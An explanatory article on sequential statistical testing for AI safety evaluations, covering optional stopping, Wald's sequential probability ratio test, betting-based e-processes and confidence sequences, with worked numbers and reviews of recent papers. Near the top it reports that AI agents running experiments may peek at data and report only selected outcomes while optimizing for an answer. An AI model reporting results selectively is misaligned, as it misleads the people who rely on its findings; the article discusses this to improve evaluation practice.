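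Fitting the alternative hypothesis to the data being tested causes a similar problem. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 500 fair coin tosses, stopping each sequence if a likelihood ratio against fairness reached 20. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2% of sequences when the alternative was fixed beforehand and in 22.5% when it was fitted to the same tosses.

Evaluators can do all of this without bad faith. Lindon, of Netflix, points out that AI agents running experiments also peek at data, follow up borderline results and report only selected outcomes, simply because they are optimizing to find an answer.

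### Sampling until the estimate looks stable

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for sending the same safety prompts to a model many times. The study gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. At temperature 0, with 100 responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 7.8%, although both had scored about 98% or 99% on the same prompts with three responses each. The larger number of responses cannot explain most of that gap, because the expected failure rate is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. A difference in grading may explain it. Collecting more responses does help show which prompts fail only occasionally.

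Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and suggested that evaluators could stop adding responses once the estimates stabilize. The experiments used a fixed number of responses per prompt (100, 50 or 20, depending on the temperature), so this kind of optional stopping did not affect the published failure rates. Broadwater left adaptive stopping to future work.

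A stable estimate is weak evidence for a certificate, though. A running average stabilizes even if it is far from the truth, because each new run has less weight than the last. After 50 runs, the next one can move the estimate by at most two percentage points. After 20 clean responses to a prompt, the estimated failure rate is zero and looks stable, but its upper bound is still 14%.

Results also tend to look stable sooner when they are favorable. Suppose an evaluator treats 59 clean runs as stable and passes the system, but otherwise continues to a total of 153 runs and allows up to three failures. A system with a 5% failure rate then passes 8.3% of the time. An adaptive rule would probably do little harm to Broadwater's main purpose, comparing average failure rates over 90 prompts, because 20 responses per prompt already make 1,800. But the paper says that adaptive stopping would preserve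 "interpretable reliability guarantees", which would require a rule with a calculated error rate.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a more developed version built by the UK AI Security Institute. The software stops sampling when the interval around a score is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine validation settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and its scores differed from those of the full evaluations by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

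Pilditch says that the package guarantees the width of an interval, but not how often the interval contains the true rate. In one simulation, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to small samples. The package also becomes five times as strict when the estimated score is below 1%, so that evaluators don't miss a rare success at a dangerous task. This protection applies only near zero, so an evaluator who scores safe behavior as a success wouldn't get it for a system that appears to be 99% safe. They would need to score failures as 1 instead.

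Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, also let evaluators stop when extra runs bring diminishing returns. They combine this rule with intervals that are somewhat wider to allow for a planned number of looks at the results.

### Which stops are harmless?

Looking at the results does no harm if the evaluator follows the original plan regardless. Stopping also cannot raise the false-pass probability if it can only turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the original plan has a 5% chance of certifying an unacceptable system. Under such a stopping rule, the system passes only on sequences of results that would also have passed under the original plan, so the chance stays at or below 5%.

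In the 153-run plan, for example, the evaluator can stop at the fourth failure because the system can no longer pass. Stopping then changes neither error probability, and it cuts the average number of runs for a system with a 5% failure rate from 153 to about 79. In the 59-run plan, stopping at the first failure cuts the average for the same system from 59 to about 19.

An evaluator may also stop early and fail the system because a pass looks unlikely or because the model has done something alarming. This can only reduce false passes, though it may also reduce power, since some acceptable systems would have recovered. Broadwater's treatment of ungraded responses is safe for the same reason. The study would have counted any such response as a failure, but the grader was able to label all 72,620. All these rules stop protecting against false passes if a failed system can try again, because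 the failure is then no longer final.

Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results is harmless too. If a power cut ends a test at run 124, the evaluator can apply the ordinary bound for 124 runs, provided that they had always planned to do so in such a case. A deadline is less safe if failing runs are slow, for the same reason that a token budget is.

### The reported failure rate

Early stopping can distort the reported failure rate even when the verdict is right. Suppose the four-look rule is applied to a system whose true failure rate is 1%, and testing continues to the 153rd run if the system does not pass earlier. Certifying this system is always correct, but its reported rate, failures divided by runs, averages only 0.68% over many such evaluations. A fixed test of 153 runs would report 1% on average. The rule stops after lucky stretches, so the later runs that would have raised the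 estimate never take place.

At a true rate of 5%, the pattern reverses. The reported rate averages 4.8%, which is nearly right, because most of these systems complete all 153 runs without ever passing. But the false-pass probability more than doubles. An evaluator who checked only whether the estimates were accurate on average would miss this increase.

The unacceptable systems that do pass have an average reported failure rate of 0.8%, less than a sixth of their true rate. Part of that gap comes from counting only the systems that pass, and would remain in a test with a fixed number of runs. In the 153-run plan, systems with a true failure rate of 5% that pass have an average reported rate of 1.7%.

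A stricter threshold at each look can bring the false-pass probability back to 5%, but the test will still tend to stop after lucky stretches, so the simple failure rate will still be too low for good systems. An analyst who pools many evaluations can remove this bias by dividing all the failures by all the runs. Averaging the separate rates leaves the bias in place because it gives a short, lucky test as much weight as a long one.

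## How does Wald's sequential test decide between pass and fail?

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) avoids the four-look rule's extra false passes by using thresholds that allow for a look after every run.

### Keeping score

After each run, the evaluator computes the likelihood ratio of the acceptable failure rate, 1%, to the unacceptable rate, 5%. The system passes if the ratio is high enough and fails if it is low enough. Otherwise, the evaluator does another run.

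For n runs with k failures, the ratio is

(0.99/0.95)^(n − k) × (0.01/0.05)^k.

Taking natural logarithms turns this product into a running score that starts at zero. A clean run adds ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0412, and a failure subtracts 1.609. With alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, the system passes when the score reaches 2.890 and fails when it drops to −2.251.

A system that never fails passes after 71 runs. Each failure postpones the earliest possible pass by 40 runs, because it takes about 39 clean runs to offset the failed one. A single failure can't fail the system, because it leaves the score no lower than −1.609, which is above the fail threshold. A second failure within the first 25 runs fails the system. The evaluator can work out the whole schedule before starting, so they don't need to calculate logarithms during the test.

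| Failures so far | System passes at run | System fails if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 151 | 25 |
| 3 | 191 | 65 |
| 4 | 231 | 105 |

The table continues in the same pattern until the test ends. On a graph of failures against runs, the boundaries are two parallel lines that rise by one failure every 40 runs. Testing continues while the number of failures so far lies between them.

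The zero-failure plan needs 59 clean runs. The SPRT needs 71 because it also lets systems pass later, after one or more failures, and the 5% limit on the probability of wrongly passing a system applies to all these chances combined. A system with a 5% failure rate passes at run 71 with probability 2.62%, at run 111 with 1.26%, at run 151 with 0.60%, and after that with 0.55%. The total is 5.03%, compared with 10.6% for the four-look rule. The excess over 5% comes from an approximation in Wald's boundaries.

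### Where the boundaries come from

Let B be the likelihood ratio at which a system passes and A the ratio at which it fails. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is at least B times as probable at 1% as at 5%. Adding up all such sequences shows that the whole chance of passing is at least B times as large at 1% as at 5%. These two chances are 1 − beta and alpha, so

alpha ≤ (1 − beta) / B.

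The same argument for sequences that end in a fail gives beta ≤ A × (1 − alpha). The MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove both inequalities in a few lines. The proof holds however often the evaluator checks the results, because it adds up the probabilities of complete sequences, each ending where the test stopped.

Wald treated the inequalities as equations and solved them for the boundaries:

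B = (1 − beta) / alpha = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and A = beta / (1 − alpha) = 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105.

Their logarithms are 2.890 and −2.251.

The equations would be exact if the ratio always landed on a boundary, but it usually jumps past, which is called overshoot. In the running example, overshoot is small at the pass boundary because a clean run raises the ratio by only 4%. A failure divides the ratio by five, so it can land far below the fail boundary. The test's real error rates therefore differ from the planned ones. An exact calculation gives a false-pass probability of 5.03% and a false-fail probability of 6.0%, well below the 10% allowed.

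*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives upper bounds on the error probabilities under Wald's approximate boundaries. The false-pass probability can be as high as alpha / (1 − beta), or 5.6% here, and the false-fail probability as high as beta / (1 − alpha), or 10.5%. Their sum is never more than alpha + beta, so at most one of them can exceed its limit. Fischer and Ramdas note that two packages for the statistical language R use the approximate boundaries anyway.

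Safe boundaries of 1/alpha and beta, which are 20 and 0.10 here, guarantee that both error rates stay within their limits. With them, a system without failures passes after 73 runs instead of 71, and the false-pass probability falls to 4.6%. Fischer and Ramdas also offer a refinement that scales up the evidence at each step by as much as the error limit allows, because any evidence beyond the boundary is useless. In their simulations, the refined test stayed within both limits and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test.

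Evaluators who score each run as failure or no failure can avoid the approximation. A short program can compute, after each run, the probability of every failure count at which the test would continue, and the evaluator can adjust the boundaries until the error rates meet their targets. In 1946, the statistician Girshick worked out exact thresholds for certain tests on this kind of binary data.

### How many runs does it take on average?

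The number of runs in the test varies by chance, but Wald's identity gives a simple way to estimate its average. The average final score equals the average number of runs times the average change in score per run. This works because the decision to do run 50, for example, depends only on the first 49 results, so if run 50 takes place, it still changes the score by the usual amount on average. The identity requires independent runs with the same failure rate and a test whose average length is finite.

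For a system that fails 1% of runs, the score rises by an average of 0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.0247 per run. If we ignore overshoot, the score ends at 2.890 in 90% of tests and at −2.251 in the other 10%, for an average of 2.376. Dividing 2.376 by 0.0247 gives an average of about 96 runs. For a system that fails 5% of runs, the score falls by an average of 0.0413 per run and ends at −1.994 on average, which gives about 48 runs. The fixed plan needs 153 runs in both cases.

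Overshoot makes the real test somewhat longer, so the exact averages with Wald's boundaries are 105 runs at a 1% failure rate and 62 at 5%. It also lowers the false-fail probability from 10% to 6%. That is close to the fixed plan's 7%, which makes these averages fairer to compare with the fixed plan's 153 runs. The SPRT saves 31% of those runs for a good system and 60% for a bad one. Part of the saving for a bad system is available without the SPRT, since an evaluator who stops the fixed plan at the fourth failure needs an average of 79 runs for a 5% system.

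*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates how large the saving can be when each observation carries only a little evidence. If both error limits are equal, the SPRT cuts the average sample by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 51% at 5% errors and 58% at 1% errors. Savings near 75% are impractical, since even 70% requires error limits of about two in ten million. With unequal limits, no minimum saving is guaranteed. Doerks and colleagues show that if the limits are also very small, the saving can almost disappear under whichever hypothesis makes the test longer.

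### Can another test do better?

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) shows that no test with equal or lower false-pass and false-fail probabilities needs fewer runs on average than the SPRT, either at the acceptable rate or at the unacceptable rate. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, because it means a test can't save runs on bad systems by using more on good ones.

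Wald had argued for this result earlier, but as *Testing randomness* (2019) recounts, that argument ignored overshoot, and the 1948 paper supplied the full proof. The theorem has three conditions:

- The runs are independent and share one failure rate.
- The test compares exactly two rates, with a fail boundary below 1 and a pass boundary above 1.
- The competing test has to match the SPRT's real error rates, which may differ from the planned ones.

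The last condition matters in the running example. Wald's boundaries give the best possible test with error probabilities of 5.03% and 6.0%, but an evaluator who accepts a 10% false-fail probability can find a shorter test.

The general proofs are technical, but *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives an elementary one for a coin that favors either heads or tails by the same known amount. It represents a strategy as a grid with a cell for every possible count of heads and tails, each marked "heads", "tails" or "toss again". The proof then changes an arbitrary strategy into the SPRT's two parallel lines, a few cells at a time. These changes raise a weighted sum of errors and tosses by at most an arbitrarily small amount, so no strategy can have a lower sum than the SPRT. The running example still relies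 on the general theorem because its rates of 1% and 5% are not symmetric in this way.

### The lower limit on the number of runs

A separate argument gives a minimum average that applies to every test, sequential or not. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For two failure rates a and b,

KL(a‖b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

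The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(a‖b) is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one run when the true rate is a and the alternative is b. KL(1%‖5%) is 0.0247 and KL(5%‖1%) is 0.0413. These are the same average changes in score as before, apart from the sign. The order of the rates matters because failures from a 5% system are stronger evidence than clean runs from a 1% system.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, breaks the standard argument into steps and measures how much each one loses. The starting point is an exact equation. The divergence of the complete record of a test equals the expected number of runs times the divergence per run, whatever the stopping rule, as long as the expected number is finite. The verdict is only a summary of that record, so its divergence cannot be larger. With p0 as the acceptable rate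 and p1 as the unacceptable rate, a test that keeps to both error limits must therefore satisfy

average runs at p0 ≥ [(1 − beta) × ln((1 − beta)/alpha) + beta × ln(beta/(1 − alpha))] / KL(p0‖p1).

The right-hand side is 2.376 / 0.0247, or 96 runs. The matching formula for a system at the unacceptable rate is

average runs at p1 ≥ [alpha × ln(alpha/(1 − beta)) + (1 − alpha) × ln((1 − alpha)/beta)] / KL(p1‖p0),

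which gives 48 runs. These are exactly Wald's estimates without overshoot, so no design that keeps errors to 5% and 10% can average fewer runs at either rate.

The SPRT's real averages of 105 and 62 runs are well above this minimum, mostly because its false-fail probability is lower than promised. For the error rates it actually achieves, the minimum is about 105 and 60 runs. Balsubramani found the same pattern when applying Wald's test to published data. The usual lower limit, calculated from the promised error rates, was often well below the number of samples used, and the limit calculated from the test's actual error rates was much closer.

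The formula also shows that making the limit on false passes (alpha) ten times stricter, from 5% to 0.5%, less than doubles the minimum number of runs for a 1% system, from 96 to 180.

### Systems between the two rates

The SPRT compares only two failure rates, 1% and 5%, but a real system can have any failure rate. The verdicts remain reliable outside this range. A system that fails more than 5% of the time passes less often than one at 5%, so the false-pass limit still holds, and a system that fails less than 1% of the time passes more often than one at 1%. The verdict for a system between the two rates depends largely on chance.

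| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average runs | Tests with no verdict after 153 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 105 | 11% |
| 2% | 67% | 127 | 24% |
| 3% | 33% | 112 | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 62 | 7% |

A system with a rate of 3% has a 33% chance of passing, about the same as its 32% chance under the fixed plan. Passing is evidence against a rate of 5% or more, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to 1%, and failing doesn't show that it is close to 5%.

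The test also takes longest for these systems, and the average number of runs peaks at about 127 for systems with a failure rate near 2%. At a failure rate of about 2.5%, the gains from clean runs and the losses from failures cancel on average, so the score reaches a boundary only through a lucky or unlucky stretch.

An average of 127 runs is still below 153, but no fixed number of runs is certain to be enough. The test always ends eventually. Four failures in a row lower the score by 6.4, more than the 5.1 between the boundaries, so every group of four runs has some chance of ending the test, wherever the score stands. The MIT notes use this kind of argument to prove that the chance of a test still running shrinks geometrically. Even so, for a 2% system, about one test in 100 has no verdict after 440 runs. An evaluator with money for 153 runs therefore cannot be sure of finishing the test,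 and cutting it off before a verdict changes its error rates.

Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only the two chosen rates. The modified Kiefer-Weiss problem is to minimize the average number of runs at some other rate while keeping the same limits on errors at 1% and 5%. According to *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008), the statistician Gary Lorden described the general structure of the solution, which is a different test from Wald's. An evaluator who expects most systems to have failure rates of 2% or 3% might prefer that test, although it needs more runs on average for systems at 1% or 5%.

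### Choosing the acceptable rate

The unacceptable rate usually comes from a safety requirement. The acceptable rate depends more on the evaluator's judgment, but it affects the whole test. In the table, the unacceptable rate is fixed at 5% and the boundaries are Wald's. The last two columns give the lower limits from the KL formulas.

| Acceptable rate | Clean runs needed to pass without a failure | Clean runs needed to offset one failure | Minimum average runs at the acceptable rate | Minimum average runs at 5% |
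|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58 | 78 | 51 | 13 |
| 1% | 71 | 39 | 96 | 48 |
| 2% | 93 | 29 | 196 | 123 |
| 3% | 139 | 25 | 486 | 347 |

The same results can therefore lead to different verdicts. A system with 80 clean runs has passed if the acceptable rate is 1%, but needs 13 more clean runs to pass if that rate is 2%.

A very low acceptable failure rate makes the test short but strict. At 0.1%, a single failure in the first 34 runs fails the system. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would fail for this reason alone 29% of the time. A higher acceptable rate makes mediocre systems less likely to fail, but the test takes far more runs.

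In the row for 0.1%, the test with Wald's boundaries certifies a system after 58 clean runs, which is one too few to keep false passes within 5%, even before counting any later passes. With the safe boundary of 20, it would require 60 clean runs.

With safe boundaries, the false-pass guarantee holds for any acceptable rate below 5% that the evaluator fixes before the first run. A poor choice only increases the number of runs needed or reduces the test's power. Choosing the rate after seeing the results weakens the guarantee, because the alternative is then fitted to the data being tested.

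### AgentAssay: the SPRT for AI agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a change has made a system worse. After editing an agent's prompt, swapping its model or adding a tool, a developer wants to know whether the agent still completes its tasks as often as before. The developer sets a required success rate and the smallest drop worth detecting. The software then runs the agent repeatedly until the results cross one of Wald's boundaries, which determines the verdict.

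AgentAssay starts from the hypothesis that the agent is good, so its alpha is the probability of failing a good agent (a false fail) and its beta is the probability of passing one that has got worse (a false pass). Swapping the names doesn't change the mathematics, because the SPRT treats both hypotheses the same way. But Bhardwaj's usual settings, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, allow up to about 10% of the agents that have got worse to pass. If an evaluator used these settings in the running example and kept AgentAssay's meanings of alpha and beta, a system would pass after 55 clean runs instead of 71.

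Bhardwaj's worked example uses a required success rate of 90% and a drop to 80%. It gives 109 runs for a fixed test and, for an SPRT, an average of 52 runs if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The paper's own formulas instead give about 54 runs for the SPRT in both cases and about 190 for the fixed test. The fixed-test formula includes extra runs for comparing two samples, which a test against a set rate doesn't need. The approximate formula for a single sample gives about 101 runs, so the SPRT saves a little under half of them, in line with the theory. The 69% saving that Bhardwaj states for the worse agent is too high.

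The measured savings are larger. Bhardwaj tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, with 25 repetitions of each combination tested. The SPRT stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of the fixed test's 100, a saving of 77.6%. The average cost of a check fell from $0.287 to $0.064.

However, the agents succeeded on every run. An SPRT on an agent that never fails always stops at the earliest run at which it can pass, which matches the reported spread of zero around 22 runs. With the settings in the worked example, it would stop at run 20. The 77.6% saving therefore applies to agents that never fail, and agents that sometimes fail would need more runs. The experiment also could not measure how often the SPRT detects a drop in the success rate, because the rate never dropped. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of zero for both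 tests for this reason, and says that experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation.

AgentAssay also offers a "warm start", in which the score begins with evidence from earlier tests of the agent. This saves runs if the agent hasn't changed, but regression tests are needed because it may have changed. AgentAssay's score counts in the opposite direction, so successes lower it and an agent passes when it falls to −2.25. Suppose the old version succeeded in all of its last 20 runs. With the settings in the worked example, the new version would start at −2.36 and pass before completing a single run.

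## How can a test stay valid whenever it is stopped?

Wald's error limits assume that the evaluator stops at whichever boundary the likelihood ratio reaches first. Suppose an evaluator certifies systems when the ratio reaches 18, but keeps testing those that reach the fail boundary in case they recover. The false-pass probability then rises from 5.03% to about 5.4%. Real evaluations also end early or run on for unplanned reasons, such as a new deadline or a manager's request for 50 more runs. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee at every stopping time, planned or not. The usual way to build one is to treat the test as a series of bets.

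### Betting against the hypothesis

The evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%. Before each run, they stake a share of their capital on a clean result. The odds are fair for a system that fails exactly 5% of the time. Such a system produces, on average, 19 clean runs for every failure, so a clean run wins 1/19 of the stake and a failure loses the whole stake. If the hypothesis is true, the expected profit is never positive, so a large profit is evidence against it. The evaluator certifies the system when the capital reaches 20, which is 1/alpha.

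With a stake of 80%, a clean run multiplies the capital by 1.042 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. These are the likelihood ratios 0.99/0.95 and 0.01/0.05 from Wald's test. Staking 80% is therefore equivalent to betting that the failure rate is 1%, and the capital is the SPRT's running score before taking logarithms. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that this equivalence holds for any pair of rates. The betting test differs from the SPRT in two ways. Its threshold is higher, 20 instead of 18, and it has no fail boundary, so the evaluator can choose when to give up.

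### Why an unacceptable system rarely reaches 20

Let s be the share of capital staked on the next run, and let q be the probability that this run fails, given everything seen so far. On average, the run multiplies the capital by

(1 − q) × (1 + s/19) + q × (1 − s) = 1 + s × (1 − 20q)/19.

This equals 1 if q is exactly 5%, and is below 1 for any positive stake if q is higher. Under the hypothesis, no bet can raise the expected capital, so it never exceeds its starting value of 1. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which applies such bets to risk control for language models, uses the same proof and also lets the failure probability change from run to run.

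Stopping makes no difference, because an evaluator who stops is in the same position as one who stakes nothing from then on. The expected capital is therefore at most 1 at any stopping time. Now suppose that the evaluator stops on reaching 20, and that this happens with probability π. The capital can never be negative, so its expected value is at least 20π. Since that value is at most 1, π is at most 1/20. In general,

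P(the capital ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

The limit is nearly exact in the running example. A system with a 5% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of reaching 20 with 80% stakes, even if testing never ends. If the evaluator keeps repeating an ordinary 5% test, the same system is certain to pass eventually.

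### E-values and e-processes

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The paper compares it to a ticket that costs one dollar and whose payout depends on the data. The payout of a single bet is an e-value, and so is the capital at the end of an evaluation. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the test is stopped, if the hypothesis is true.

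E-values from successive batches can be multiplied, even if the result of the first batch prompted the second. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation. Suppose one team does 40 clean runs and stops with a capital of 5.2. A second team sees this promising result and adds 33 clean runs, which multiply the capital by 3.9. This brings it to 20.3, which is enough to certify the system. If the second batch had gone badly, the teams would still have had to multiply by its e-value.

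An evaluation that ends early still yields a p-value, equal to 1 divided by the highest capital reached so far, that remains valid under optional stopping. After 50 clean runs the capital is 7.9, which gives a p-value of 0.13. An evaluator who had planned exactly 50 runs could report 0.08 for the same results.

### The price of free stopping

Betting on a 1% rate requires more clean runs than a plan of fixed size.

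| Failures | Runs needed in a fixed-size plan | Runs needed when betting on 1% | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 20 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | 29 |

If a system gets three successive chances to pass, one under each fixed-size plan, the false-pass probability rises to 9.3%. The betting test keeps that probability below 5%, even though a system can pass at any of the test's rows or at any later one.

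For a system at the acceptable rate of 1%, the betting test reaches the threshold of 20 after about 122 runs on average, fewer than the 153 runs of the fixed plan that meets both error limits. Ramdas and colleagues report more generally that the best fixed test has more power at a given sample size, but that an evaluator who stops as soon as the evidence suffices needs about as many observations on average, or fewer. However, the betting test has no maximum length, and it has less power than the fixed plan if the budget runs out at 153 runs.

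### How much to stake

The false-pass guarantee holds for any stake between 0% and 100%, but the stake strongly affects how soon a good system passes.

| Share of capital staked | Failure rate this bets on | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Average runs for a 1% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 287 | 309 | about 370 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 116 | 144 | about 160 |
| 80% | 1% | 73 | 113 | about 120 |
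| 95% | 0.25% | 62 | 124 | about 165 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 59 | 151 | about 710 |
| 100% | 0% | 59 | never | no finite average |

An evaluator who stakes all their capital on every run is betting that the system never fails. Each run without a failure multiplies the capital by 1/0.95, so it reaches 20 at run 59. This is equivalent to the earlier zero-failure plan. A single failure reduces the capital to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

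In this example, an evaluator who keeps 1% of the capital in reserve still certifies a system after 59 clean runs, because the zero-failure plan's capital slightly exceeds 20 by then. A system that fails once can still pass at run 151. A much larger reserve is better for a system whose true failure rate is 1%.

Among fixed stakes, 80% is the best for such a system because it gives the highest average growth in the logarithm of the capital. Gains and losses multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm determines how fast the capital grows over many runs. The physicist John Kelly introduced this criterion for gambling in 1956. Ramdas and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio always maximizes this growth rate when there is a single hypothesis and a single alternative. The rate here is 0.0247 per run, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. Maximizing the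 expected capital instead would favour staking everything on every run of a 1% system, which leads to almost certain ruin.

### Bets that learn and bets that hedge

An evaluator seldom knows a system's failure rate, and a fixed bet on 1% does badly if that guess is wrong. As in the SPRT, gains and losses cancel at a failure rate of about 2.5%. Above that rate the capital tends to shrink, even though any system with a failure rate below 5% should eventually pass.

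One remedy is to let the bet learn. Before each run, the evaluator estimates the failure rate from the earlier runs and bets on that estimate. The estimate must never be exactly zero, since betting on zero means staking everything. A simple choice is

(failures so far + 1) / (runs so far + 100),

which starts at 1% and falls to about 0.6% after 60 clean runs. When the estimate is 5% or more, the evaluator stakes nothing. The guarantee is unaffected, because the evaluator sets each stake before seeing the run on which it depends.

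Wald mentioned such plug-in bets in passing, and Robbins and Siegmund analyzed them in 1974. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed them for any score between 0 and 1, so an evaluator can also use them when a grader gives partial credit. They adapt the stakes to how much the scores vary, and suggest limiting the possible loss on any one observation to half or three quarters of the capital so that it can never reach zero.

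Another remedy is to hedge by dividing the initial capital among several accounts, each used to bet on a different failure rate. The evaluator certifies the system when the total reaches 20. A weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process if the evaluator sets the weights in advance. This is called the method of mixtures. Ramdas and colleagues trace it to Ville and Wald, and Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed it from the late 1960s.

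The next table compares these methods. The mixture puts a third of the capital on each of 0.1%, 1% and 3%.

| Failures | Fixed bet on 1% | Learning bet | Mixture of three bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 69 | 72 |
| 1 | 113 | 122 | 129 |
| 2 | 153 | 167 | 173 |

With no failures, both alternatives certify a system slightly faster than the fixed bet, because they bet more on failure rates below 1%. They are slower after one or two failures, but they can certify systems that the fixed bet would usually fail to certify. In the long run, the mixture's capital grows for any system with a failure rate below about 3.9%, and the learning bet's capital grows for any system with a rate below 5%. Certification can take a long time, since even a perfectly tuned bet needs about 610 runs on average to certify a system with a 3% failure rate.

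*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* states how much a mixture can lose by hedging. The total is never less than the amount in the best account, so with three accounts that start equal, it is at least a third of what the best bet would have reached alone. At worst, the evaluator has to wait until that bet alone would have reached 60 instead of 20, which takes about 27 more clean runs with a bet on 1%.

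Evaluators can also choose a betting strategy from pilot runs. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) uses pilot data in its design but excludes those runs from the evidence. This is legitimate if the evaluator labels the runs as a pilot before seeing their results.

### Confidence sequences

The bets so far test only one failure rate, 5%. An evaluator can use the same runs to play a separate game against every possible rate. For example, the game for 2% tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 2%, at odds that are fair if the rate is exactly 2%. When the capital in a game reaches 20, the evaluator rules out that game's rate. The rates that remain after each run form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, every interval in the series contains the true rate.

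Playing so many games does not raise the chance of error. Ruling out a false rate is not an error, so the sequence can go wrong only if the evaluator rules out the true rate. Only one game tests that rate, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that its capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

After 100 clean runs, the learning bet from before gives an upper bound of 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for the exact bound at a planned sample size. After 300 clean runs, the bounds are 1.5% and 1.0%. Ramdas and colleagues report that confidence sequences are typically 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals. The relative gap eventually grows with the number of runs, because the intervals must allow for the slow drift that Khinchin's law describes.

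A confidence sequence also lets the evaluator choose which threshold to report after seeing the results, because all the bounds hold simultaneously. An evaluator who set out to rule out 5% and finds that the bound has fallen below 2% may certify the system at 2%.

Robbins and Darling introduced confidence sequences in the 1960s, along with tests that eventually reject any false hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues write that these ideas remained a small niche until around 2017. Howard and colleagues extended them in 2021 to many kinds of data whose distribution is unknown. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bet differently against each candidate value, which gave much narrower intervals, especially for scores that vary little.

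Researchers now apply the method to language models. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) samples a model's answers to one question repeatedly and stops once it can certify that a chosen answer is the model's most common one. A mixture of bets gives a lower bound on that answer's probability. A separate bound covers answers that have not yet appeared, since one of them could be more common than the chosen answer. The user has to choose the answer before sampling, and the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds confidence sequences for benchmark scores while also choosing which questions to ask.

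### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Some evaluators, such as users of optstop, update an interval as results arrive and stop when it is narrow enough. In *CELEUS* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues measured how this affects the error rate. They tested Cer-Eval, a 2025 method that groups similar questions and samples from the groups until the interval reaches a target width. On synthetic data, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time when sampling stopped. Four methods based on e-processes missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time.

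Repeated updating is only one cause of the 16.1%. Cer-Eval's guarantee applies to groups fixed in advance, but the practical algorithm also learns the groups from the same results it uses to calculate the interval. The figure shows that a method can lose its guarantee when the same results determine both the design of the test and its conclusion. It does not show how often Cer-Eval goes wrong on real benchmarks, because Zhou and colleagues chose the synthetic setting to expose this weakness.

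CELEUS starts with a large pool of questions. A small language model helps predict which ones the tested model will get wrong. The method then obtains correct answers for a selection of the questions, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable. It weights the results to correct for this uneven selection, so that the estimate used for each bet is right on average. It keeps betting against candidate scores until the interval is 5 percentage points wide.

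| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Labels needed by a basic e-process method | Labels needed by CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The savings in labels are relative to another anytime-valid method, which picks questions at random. With a random sample whose size is fixed in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 1,540 labels. CELEUS, which can be stopped at any time, still uses at least twice as many.

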